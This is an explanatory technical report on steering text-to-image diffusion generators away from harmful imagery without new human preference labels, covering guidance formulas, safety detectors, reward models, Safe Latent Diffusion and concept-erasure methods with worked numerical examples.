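# Reducing harmful outputs from image generators without human preference labels

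## How image generators work and how their safety is usually trained and measured

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 2, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. These generators can produce nudity, gore and other harmful imagery, sometimes when nobody asked for it. To correct this, developers often first have people compare generated images and judge which is better or safer. Each judgement is called a preference label. Developers can instead train or guide the generator with an automatic objective, which is a quantity that a computer calculates without new human labels. The objective can come from a written description of harm, an existing classifier of unsafe images, a vision-language model (a network that handles pictures and text together), or machine-made examples of safe and unsafe content.

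Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, because its makers released it publicly and anyone can modify it.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Doing this directly on pixels is slow and takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. One compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and the other turns the latent back into an image. With a compression factor of 8 in each direction, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

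A training step then goes as follows. The encoder turns a training image into its latent. The computer draws random noise ε and mixes it into the latent, in an amount that depends on a time step t, which gives a noisy latent z_t. A denoising network receives z_t, the time step and an encoding c of the image's caption, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average squared error of that guess:

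L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

A separate network called a text encoder turns the caption's words into lists of numbers. The denoiser receives these lists through cross-attention layers, where each region of the latent uses information from the words relevant to it.

To generate a picture, the system encodes the prompt, fills a latent with random noise, runs the denoiser repeatedly, often for around 50 steps, and decodes the result (*A-STAR*, 2023). Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise. The early steps largely determine the composition and the later ones fill in detail, so a method that intervenes late can change a detail such as a bloodstain more easily than the layout of a scene.

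### Classifier-free guidance

The prompt's pull on the picture is adjustable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replace the caption with an empty placeholder in a random share of training cases, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the network makes both predictions at every step, and the system combines them:

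ε_guided = ε_without + s × (ε_with − ε_without)

Here s is the guidance scale, and the formula applies to each of the thousands of numbers in the latent. Suppose that for one of them the network predicts noise of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 0 the result is 0.20, and the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 it is 0.30, the ordinary prediction for that prompt. At s = 7.5 it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well above both predictions. *Generative Models* (2026) describes scales above 1 as actively shifting away from the unguided prediction. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × ε_with − w × ε_without, where w = s − 1, so w = 6.5 also gives 0.95.

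Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions should improve the picture because it moves the latent toward a better match with the prompt. If both predictions were exact, subtracting ε_with − ε_without from the latent would move it in the direction that most quickly raises log p(c | z_t), the log-probability of the prompt given the latent. This would have the same effect as guiding the picture with a classifier, without having to train one. Real networks only approximate this, and Ho and Salimans point out that the difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. Strong guidance also makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike. Still, the classifier interpretation explains why the formula is useful for safety. Replacing the prompt with a description of harm and reversing the sign moves the picture away from that harm.

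### CLIP, a shared space for words and pictures

Early versions of Stable Diffusion take their text encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both output a list of numbers (an embedding) of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training pulled the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushed those of the N² − N mismatched pairs apart.

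Closeness here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, and their similarities fall in a narrow range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4 for images and captions. A similarity of 0.3 can therefore indicate a good match, and whether an image is closer to one phrase than to another usually matters more than the value itself.

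CLIP can use this comparison to classify images. For example, it can label a photograph "a dog" or "a cat" by picking the phrase whose embedding is closer to the photograph's. The phrases don't have to be about animals, so safety researchers came to use CLIP to classify generated images as well as to encode prompts.

### Where the unsafe images come from

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B-en, about 2.32 billion English image–text pairs scraped from the web. The dataset's creators had marked potentially inappropriate images but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers chose not to exclude them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) examined one consequence in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Of the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body" in CLIP's embedding space, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% when the phrase was varied across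 50 countries. They then used the same phrases as prompts for Stable Diffusion, generating 100 images per country. More than 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35% across the 50 countries. The generator had learned this association from its training data and reproduced it even though the prompt didn't mention nudity.

To measure the problem more widely, the same researchers built I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users. They chose 26 keywords under seven headings (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures for each keyword, and took the prompts behind the top 250 results, minus duplicates. Perspective API, an automatic rater of offensive language, rates only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, but by the researchers'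 automatic count, 34% to 52% of the resulting images were inappropriate, depending on the heading. The prompts don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose keywords related to harmful content, but they do show that a list of forbidden words would miss most of the prompts that produce inappropriate images.

Besides screening prompts, developers can filter the training data or the finished images. Removing unsafe images before training takes a lot of computation at scale, according to Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, and Han and Li (2026) warn in *ForceForget* that it can harm a generator's performance in unforeseen ways. Developers can also run a classifier over finished images and withhold any it flags. Stable Diffusion ships with such a checker, but a user who runs the model directly can bypass it. Filters on prompts and outputs leave the generator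 itself unchanged, while steering changes what it produces, either through new parameters or through intervention while the image forms.

### The usual route through preference labels

The standard way to adjust a generator's behaviour follows a recipe from language models. People rank two or more images that a generator made from the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, trains on these rankings until it can give a new image a single number that tracks what people would prefer. Developers then fine-tune the generator, which means that they continue its training, to push that number up. With r(x, c) for the reward of image x under prompt c, the aim is to maximise

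J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ]

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the images that a generator with parameters θ makes from them. In practice the generator produces a batch of images, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the denoising steps behind high-scoring images more probable. A variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images.

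None of this favours safety by itself. Rewarding faithfulness to the prompt encourages unsafe images whenever the prompt is unsafe, and Kumar and colleagues centre their method on this conflict. The remedy within the standard recipe is to collect labels specifically about safety, but doing so raises difficulties.

In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) call human comparison the gold standard for judging image generators, but say it is costly to scale up. They gathered 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images just to check their own automatic test, and the questions asked only about the number, colour and position of objects.

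Comparing images for safety is also unpleasant, because raters have to look at both images to judge which is safer. If they compared the images Stable Diffusion generates from the I2P prompts, the detectors would flag around four in ten of them. Any new harm category or generator would require another round of labeling.

Annotators also disagree with one another. In the same study by Ghosh and colleagues, two annotators agreed 88% of the time on whether an image was correct, and all five raters agreed on 860 of the 1,200 images. Those were questions like how many cars are in the street, and harm is far more open to dispute. Schramowski and colleagues observe that a professional artist and a four-year-old child have different requirements. A reward model combines such differences into one number, along with taste, realism and fit to the prompt. An automatic objective still has this problem,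 since the detectors it may rely on were also built using human judgements, but it can save developers from collecting new ones.

The last complaint is that labels become outdated. Fine-tuning changes the mistakes a generator makes, but a stored set of comparisons still describes the old ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that fixed preference data often cannot keep up with unsafe content that emerges during training. They are promoting a rival method, and their argument applies to any fixed set of pairs, including one produced by a machine. This is a weaker reason to avoid human labels than cost or exposure, because a reward model can score new images throughout training, although it cannot learn a new notion of harm without new labels.

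### How researchers measure safety and fidelity

Researchers report how many unsafe images a generator still produces, along with its fidelity, meaning how well it still follows harmless prompts and keeps its image quality. They measure fidelity because a generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would also produce no unsafe images.

For the first, they mostly run the I2P prompts and use detectors to count harmful content. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and a NudeNet count is the number of detections across the generated images. Kumar and colleagues report a count of 646 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4. The count depends on the settings. Han and Li accept a detection at a confidence of 0.6 or more, while *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate.

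Q16 covers a broader range of harm. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, made it by tuning CLIP's text prompts on photographs that people had rated as morally good or bad. It is named after a question for people who document datasets, about whether the data contain anything that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Q16 is designed to err towards flagging. The inappropriate rate is the share of images that Q16, NudeNet or both flag. For Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P, *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports 39% and *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 48.9%, so rates are safer to compare within a paper than between papers.

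The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is one of three recurring measures of fidelity. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. FID estimates how far the distribution of generated images is from that of a set of real images, so lower is better. It doesn't take prompts into account. Schramowski and colleagues measured an FID of 14.43 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 using COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs.

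CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Hessel and colleagues devised it to grade captions for a given image, and researchers who study image generators use it to grade images for a given prompt. It takes the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the text, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies by 2.5 to spread the usual range over 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75.

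GenEval tests more specific abilities, using 553 prompts that follow templates such as "a photo of three cars". The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector checks whether everything the prompt names is present and correct, with CLIP used for colours. Each image passes or fails, and the overall score is the average of the six tasks' pass rates. Recent systems score close to the maximum. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94, and *EPIC* (2026) treats the original test as secondary because of saturation and drift in its evaluator. Scores for the older generators used in safety research still have room to rise or fall. Kumar and colleagues, for example, start from 42.08%.

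## What makes an objective automatic, and the human judgement that remains in it

An automatic objective is a function that takes an image x, or the noisy latent z_t of an unfinished one, usually together with the prompt c, and returns a number without anyone labelling images for the purpose. The developer uses that number to train or guide the generator. If the number measures how unsafe the image is, it is a harm score. The function may contain neural networks that other people trained earlier for other purposes, even if that training used human labels.

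A learned reward model also returns a number without anyone present, but people had to compare images before it could exist. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built one that researchers call HPSv2. They started from a version of CLIP and used its cosine similarity between prompt and image, divided by a constant τ, as the score s. For two images made from the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

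p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 become scores of 28 and 27, and p is 0.73. Training adjusted the encoders to raise p whenever the annotator had chosen the first image. The finished model computes its score the way CLIP does, but with different embeddings. Anyone who downloads it can use it without collecting any labels, so a learned reward model can be part of an automatic objective.

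AI feedback replaces human annotators with a model and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, had GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI's vision-language model, rate images for prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. They then trained a new reward model on the resulting 1.2 million preference choices. A direct automatic objective skips the reward model and uses the vision-language model's answer directly. The extra stage can obscure the safety signal, because their reward model learns from the average of the four ratings. An image rated 5, 5, 5 and a 1 for harmlessness (average 4) therefore ranks above one rated 3, 3, 3 and a 5 for harmlessness (average 3.5).

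Output filtering can use the same detector as an automatic objective, but it leaves the generator unchanged. The detector's score becomes an objective only when it feeds back into image generation or the generator's training.

### Where the harm signal comes from

In many methods, the developer writes a phrase describing what counts as harmful, and the method steers the generator away from that phrase's embedding. Safe Latent Diffusion does this during denoising, and concept erasure does it by changing the generator's parameters. Kumar and colleagues' SafeDiffusion-R1 rewards images for being close to a prompt embedding shifted towards a set of safe phrases.

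Other methods take the signal from a detector such as NudeNet or Q16, or from a vision-language model that answers a question about the picture. In one of their comparison runs, Kumar and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount, such as 5, from the reward whenever LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, classified an image as matching a description of unsafe content. A developer can also supply example images and measure how much a new picture resembles them. Another option, used in AlignGuard, is to produce pairs of safe and unsafe images with software and train the generator to favour the safe image in each pair.

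### What the claim "no human labels" assumes

Researchers often advertise such methods as free of human labels, both in safety work and elsewhere. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to insert errors into captions, for example by changing "inside" to "outside", and trains the generator to fit each image to its true caption rather than the altered one. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs professional photographs with copies in which a weaker model has redrawn the most eye-catching regions.

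To conclude from "no human labels" that human judgement plays no part, a reader has to accept four statements:

1. Nobody labelled images for this project.
2. No network inside the objective learned from people's judgements about harm.
3. No network inside the objective learned from people's ratings of images on any other question.
4. No person chose what the objective treats as good or harmful.

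The evidence in these papers supports the claim that nobody labelled images for the project, but not that no person chose what counts as good. Xian and colleagues use images from a dataset that people curated. Chen and colleagues take their photographs from a collection filtered on aesthetic criteria, keep the more colourful ones, and acknowledge that real images "implicitly reflect human judgments". For safety objectives, claims about the networks need checking against each network's training data.

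### The ratings behind the components

CLIP comes closest to being free of human ratings. It learned from web captions, which people wrote for reasons other than rating images. The captions still carried some attitudes to harm. Schramowski and colleagues, who developed Q16, expected CLIP to have absorbed some knowledge of what people find inappropriate, and an analysis of its image embeddings supported this.

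Q16 adds explicit moral ratings of photographs from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which holds 2,941 images rated by 2,716 annotators. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples, which left 1,267 in the neutral middle. The best version of Q16 classified 96.3% of images correctly in cross-validation, but the test excluded the neutral images. The researchers warn that Q16's notion of inappropriateness may mainly reflect the people who made and rated the data. An objective that uses Q16 applies those people's moral views to every image it scores.

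It is harder to say whether NudeNet counts as automatic. According to the developer's notes, notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, people labelled the 12,000 images used for the detector's first version. Software labelled the 160,000 images used for the second, partly from heat maps showing which regions of an image led to a classifier's decision. The package's classifier sorts images into "safe" and "unsafe", so somebody had already decided what counted as explicit before the automatic labelling began.

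According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), the NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images taken from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The centre knows or suspects that nearly 680 of them are abuse images or other harmful material of minors. It also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or used a classifier trained on it. Using a ready-made detector spares new raters from looking at harmful pictures but doesn't undo the harm to the people in its training data.

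The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model that scores how attractive an image looks. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, trained the first version on 4,000 samples scored from 0 to 10 and the second on much larger collections. One holds 250,000 photographs from a photography website, most with several ratings from 1 to 10. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* describes another, which has more than 176,000 user ratings of machine-made images. LAION also relied on human judgement to choose the model, picking the one whose rankings looked best in its makers' "subjective view", although some alternatives had slightly lower error.

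These ratings concern beauty, not harm. Wu and colleagues note that the predictor was used in cleaning the data for Stable Diffusion, so people's tastes helped select the pictures the generator learned from. Those tastes therefore also affect a method that steers Stable Diffusion using the generator's own predictions.

HPSv2 depends most directly on human ratings. Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and 7 to check the rankings, and obtained 798,090 choices between pairs of images. They used 645,090 of these choices for training. These came from rankings of 107,515 sets of four images, with six pairs per set. Wu and colleagues told the annotators to judge how images looked and how well they matched the prompt, and to rank a sharp, attractive image above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. They did not ask the annotators to judge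 harm, and they had filtered out prompts that an automatic rater scored as too explicit, then applied the stricter safety checker of DALL-E 2.

To make HPSv2, Wu and colleagues retrained the last 20 of the 32 layers in CLIP's image encoder and the last 11 of the 24 in its text encoder. This raised agreement with the annotators on test comparisons from 65.1% to 83.3%. Agreement fell only to 82.9% when they left the text encoder unchanged, but to 78.4% when they left the image encoder unchanged, so most of what HPSv2 learned about preferences is probably in its image embeddings. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, agreed with the annotators 76.8% of the time, so much of what they preferred was probably how the images looked.

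Other reward models contain safety judgements. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images for harmlessness, fidelity and fit to the prompt, and the project collected 136,892 compared pairs. A developer who replaced HPSv2 with ImageReward would add human judgements of harm to the objective without collecting new ones.

### Does SafeDiffusion-R1 use a learned reward model?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their method works with "no supervised data or learned reward model". As worded, this contradicts their account of the experiments, where they compute their reward from HPSv2's embeddings and call HPSv2 "a clip-based reward model for human preference alignment".

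The remaining human judgement is clearest in the reward for harmless prompts. In the paper's formula, this reward is the dot product of the image's and prompt's HPSv2 embeddings, which is the HPSv2 score apart from a factor of 100. On harmless prompts, then, training directly maximises a learned reward model's score. For a harmful prompt, the formula first shifts the prompt's embedding towards safety, but the image's embedding still comes from an encoder fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of human choices.

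The abstract makes the narrower claim that the method avoids fine-tuning specialised reward models to tell safe from unsafe, and this is true. Kumar and colleagues collected no new labels and trained no network to recognise harm. HPSv2's annotators weren't judging harm either, so the direction from unsafe to safe must come from the anchor phrases. The main experiments used five safe phrases and three unsafe ones.

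SafeDiffusion-R1 uses an existing reward model for general preferences, HPSv2, and none for safety. The original CLIP might work as well as HPSv2 here, but the paper's comparison of reward designs includes no run that computes the same steered reward with the original CLIP, so readers can't tell from it how much the choices of HPSv2's annotators contributed. Those choices may matter more for fidelity than for safety, since the annotators judged how images looked and how well they fit the prompt.

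### Three grades of "automatic"

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for several standards. It helps to separate three grades, each stricter than the one before:

- *No new labels*: nobody labelled images for this objective, though its networks may have learned from older labels of any kind.
- *No safety labels*: in addition, no network in the objective learned from people's judgements about harm, nudity or morality.
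- *No human ratings*: in addition, no network in the objective learned from people's ratings of images on any question, including beauty.

Web captions don't count as ratings here, and detectors that researchers use only to measure the results don't count as part of the objective.

| Source of the harm signal | Strictest grade it meets | What stands in the way of a stricter grade |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases compared with images in the original CLIP | No human ratings | Nothing |
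| Safe Latent Diffusion and concept erasure, starting from words | No safety labels, arguably no human ratings | Aesthetic ratings helped select Stable Diffusion's training images |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | No safety labels | HPSv2 learned from human choices |
| NudeNet or Q16 | No new labels | The detectors rest on judgements about explicitness or morality |
| A vision-language model's answers | No new labels, possibly stricter | Any human feedback in the model's own training |
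| Example images | No new labels, if the examples were already sorted | A researcher who picks unsafe examples by hand is labelling them |
| Machine-made pairs, as in AlignGuard | No new labels, possibly stricter | Any ratings behind the models that make or check the pairs |

Some classifications are debatable. Kumar and colleagues chose how strongly to shift the prompt by comparing nudity rates on validation prompts. If a detector such as NudeNet supplied those rates, safety labels influenced the shift strength used in the objective, even though no safety detector computes the reward.

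At every grade, a person still decides what counts as harm. Even an objective built on the original CLIP needs phrases that someone has to write or approve. One of the safe phrases in SafeDiffusion-R1 is "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", which borrows a category from American film ratings. Another includes "no nudity, no gore, no weapons", although the three unsafe phrases all concern sex.

NudeNet's second version has 16 classes, including "provocative, but covered" breasts and genitalia for women but not for men. It also detects exposed feet, bellies and armpits. These three account for 342 of the 646 detections that Kumar and colleagues count as nudity in images from unmodified Stable Diffusion.

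Writing instructions for a vision-language model involves the same choice. The criteria for GPT-4 Vision's harmlessness ratings name privacy violations but not self-harm, while I2P has a category for self-harm but no separate one for privacy violations. Kumar and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft a longer set of anchor phrases. Its developers' views on safety shaped how that model was trained, and the researchers still had to decide whether to accept its list.

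## Harm described in words: steering with the generator's own reading of unsafe text

### Negative prompts

The simplest way to steer with a description of harm is a negative prompt, a second text that names what the picture should leave out. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney accept one. It is useful because image generators handle negation in an ordinary prompt badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", whom Stable Diffusion almost always draws with one. Entering "a mustache" as a negative prompt works better because the generator negates it by subtraction, so the text encoder only has to represent a mustache.

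In its barest form, the method reverses the sign in classifier-free guidance:

ε_guided = ε_without − η × (ε_harm − ε_without)

Here ε_harm is the noise that the network predicts when the harm phrase is the prompt, and η sets the strength. Users also want the picture they asked for, so a common version keeps the ordinary guidance formula and puts ε_harm in place of the unprompted prediction:

ε_guided = ε_harm + s × (ε_with − ε_harm)

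In the earlier guidance example, the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with one, so guidance at s = 7.5 gives 0.95. If the network predicts 0.34 for the harm phrase, using that phrase as a negative prompt changes the result to 0.34 + 7.5 × (−0.04) = 0.04. If it predicts 0.22, the result is 0.82. In the second case, the harm phrase moves the prediction only 0.02 from its no-prompt value, but the output still drops from 0.95 to 0.82. A negative prompt alters nearly every number in the latent at every step, whether or not the picture is becoming harmful.

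Schramowski and colleagues used a negative prompt as a baseline on the I2P prompts, and it cut the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 18%. They object that it always changes the images significantly. A developer who fills the negative prompt with safety terms also takes a useful tool away from users.

### Subtracting only where the harm is

Schramowski and colleagues designed Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) to make smaller changes. It needs no training or detector. Its harm phrase lists 20 items modelled on the content policies of services such as DALL-E, including hate, harassment, violence, nudity, blood, drug use, theft, weapons and cruelty. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, users of the released version can read and edit the phrase.

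At each denoising step the network makes three predictions: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with the harm phrase. SLD combines them as follows:

ε_guided = ε_without + s × (ε_with − ε_without − γ)

γ = μ × (ε_harm − ε_without)

The safety term γ points towards the harm, and the minus sign in front of it turns the picture away. The scale μ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

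μ = min(1, s_safe × |ε_with − ε_harm|) if ε_with − ε_harm < λ, and 0 otherwise

The safety scale s_safe ranges from 200 to 5,000 in the recommended settings, so μ reaches its ceiling of 1 even for small differences. Schramowski and colleagues call λ the safety threshold, but it applies to individual numbers in the latent rather than to a harm score for the whole image.

The formula above has min(1, …), but their paper has max(1, …) in both the equation and the pseudo-code. This must be a mistake, because they write that they clip the scale to avoid visual artefacts and that raising s_safe merely sets more values to 1, which both require a minimum. Koulischer and colleagues also use a minimum when they restate the formula.

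A worked example shows how much the choice between the minimum and the printed maximum matters. With the medium setting, s_safe is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. The predictions are still 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.34 with the harm phrase. Because ε_with − ε_harm is −0.04, which is below λ, the safety term is active. The unclipped scale is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40, and the minimum reduces μ to 1. Then γ = 1 × (0.34 − 0.20) = 0.14, and the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.14) = −0.10, where ordinary guidance would give 0.95. With the printed maximum, μ would stay at 40 and the result would be −41.05, although Schramowski and colleagues say that predictions should stay between −1 and 1.

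If the harm phrase instead gives 0.22, the difference is 0.08. This is above λ, so μ and γ are both 0 and the SLD result remains 0.95, whereas the negative prompt changed it to 0.82.

Oddly, the test depends on the sign of the difference. If the prompt's prediction is 0.30, a harm prediction of 0.34 activates the term, but one of 0.26 doesn't, even though it is just as close. Koulischer and colleagues describe the scale as a heuristic that switches on when the two predictions overlap. The formula fits that description only loosely, since a number also passes the test when the prompt's prediction is far below the harm phrase's.

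Two further parameters control timing. During a warm-up of δ steps, SLD computes γ but doesn't apply it, so the prompt alone settles the composition. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. SLD stores a running average ν of past safety terms, starting from 0, and adds a share of it to the current one:

γ_t = μ × (ε_harm − ε_without) + s_m × ν_t

ν_{t+1} = β × ν_t + (1 − β) × γ_t

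In the medium setting, s_m is 0.3 and β is 0.4. If the first term stays at 0.14, γ starts at 0.14, rises to 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.084 = 0.165 at the second step, and levels off at 0.20. The average also builds up during the warm-up, which helps SLD correct harmful content that already fills much of the picture when the warm-up ends.

### From weak to strong

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings. To test these settings, they generated ten images for each I2P prompt and separately measured FID on COCO captions.

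| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Momentum s_m | Inappropriate rate on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts reduce harm less than SLD does. Their figures support this only for the strong and maximum settings, since the negative prompt's 18% is slightly better than the medium setting's result. A better argument for the milder settings is that they change the picture less than a negative prompt does. At the maximum setting, the threshold is so high that almost every number falls below it and is adjusted, and the pictures change about as much as with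 a negative prompt.

The remaining 9% probably overstates the harm, because the detectors' false-positive rate is about that high. Some batches are much worse than the average. Over 25 I2P prompts, 96% of the images in unmodified Stable Diffusion's worst batch of ten would on average be inappropriate, and the maximum setting lowers this only to 60%. False positives inflate the 60% as well.

SLD can only subtract what the network can predict from the harm phrase, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe images from the training data. The method did still work after moderate filtering. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered out sexual images before training, and SLD's maximum setting cut that model's inappropriate rate on the sexual prompts from 29% to 5%. Because SLD relies on what the network has learned about harm, anyone can also flip the sign of γ to steer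 the generator toward harmful content.

### Training the subtraction into the parameters

A user who runs SLD can switch it off. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) makes the change permanent by fine-tuning the generator to predict the negatively guided noise by itself. The method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), is a form of concept erasure that needs only the concept's name, not training images.

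ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original network, with parameters θ*, and trains another copy, with parameters θ. The computer produces a noisy latent z_t using the generator itself, and both copies predict its noise. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which compares ESD with newer methods, gives the loss in this form:

L = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − (ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η × [ε_θ*(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)])‖² ]

The expression in round brackets is the bare negative-prompt formula, with c as the concept to erase. Suppose the frozen network predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.34 for "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06. Once the trained copy predicts 0.06 for "nudity", ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.06 − 0.20) = −0.85, if the unprompted prediction hasn't changed. The original network would have given 1.25, so the word now shifts the guided prediction by the same amount in the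 opposite direction, away from nudity.

ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) recommends it for artistic styles, because it removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt mentions him and barely changes other artists' styles. ESD-u trains all the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. The paper recommends this variant for nudity, which many I2P prompts produce without mentioning it.

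Removing nudity may not require ESD-u. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that a related method, SDD, reduced nudity significantly more than ESD-x while training only the cross-attention layers. SDD trains the network to treat the concept like an empty prompt, so the target in the example would be 0.20 instead of 0.06. The paper speculates that negative guidance is a poor training target for something as common as nudity. If so, the choice of layers matters less than ESD's creators thought.

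Other critics point to side effects. *All but One* (2023) finds that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb other concepts, and *CRCE* (2025) argues that ESD ignores how the target concept relates to neighbouring ones. Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues say that ESD removes more nudity than SLD does, and more than filtering the training data did for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

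ESD remains a standard point of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x, trained for 200 updates per concept. It is less clear whether ESD works on newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that generator uses a different procedure for moving from noise to image. But in *Steering Fields*, Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026) ran ESD on FLUX1, a generator of the same general type, and it reduced nudity considerably, so the obstacle may lie in the implementation.

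### Adjusting the strength to the picture

Neither a negative prompt nor ESD checks how likely an unfinished picture is to become harmful. Koulischer and colleagues trace this to the mathematics. Let p be the probability that the harm phrase describes the unfinished picture. A negative prompt with strength λ favours pictures in proportion to 1/p^λ, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. It therefore keeps pushing after the picture is already safe. Their alternative, Dynamic Negative Guidance, favours pictures in proportion to 1 − p, which hardly changes once p is small. Differentiating log(1 − p) gives a strength that depends on p:

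ε_guided = ε_without − λ₀ × p / (1 − p) × (ε_harm − ε_without)

p acts as a harm score because the strength rises with it. With λ₀ = 5, the strength is about 0.05 when p is 0.01, 5 when p is 0.5, and 45 when p is 0.9.

The method estimates p without a detector. It starts from a low guess, such as 0.01. At each step the network predicts where the latent will go next, once with the harm phrase (m_harm) and once without it (m_without). The method then compares both predictions with the latent z that the step actually produces:

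log p_new = log p_old + (‖z − m_without‖² − ‖z − m_harm‖²) / (2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise added at that step. If z is closer to the harm prediction, p rises. If the squared distances are 1.0 and 0.8 and the variance is 0.1, log p rises by 1, which raises p from 0.01 to about 0.027. In practice, the researchers damp these changes and add a small upward bias.

They tested the method mainly by removing one class of image, such as aeroplanes, from generators trained on two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (tiny photographs). When they tuned each method to remove nearly all of the class, theirs preserved quality and variety better than negative prompts or SLD. SLD did better on quality at weaker settings, perhaps because it adjusts each number in the latent separately. They set SLD's threshold to 0.04, which performed well in their own search. They attribute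 that value to SLD's creators, whose recommended range stops at 0.03.

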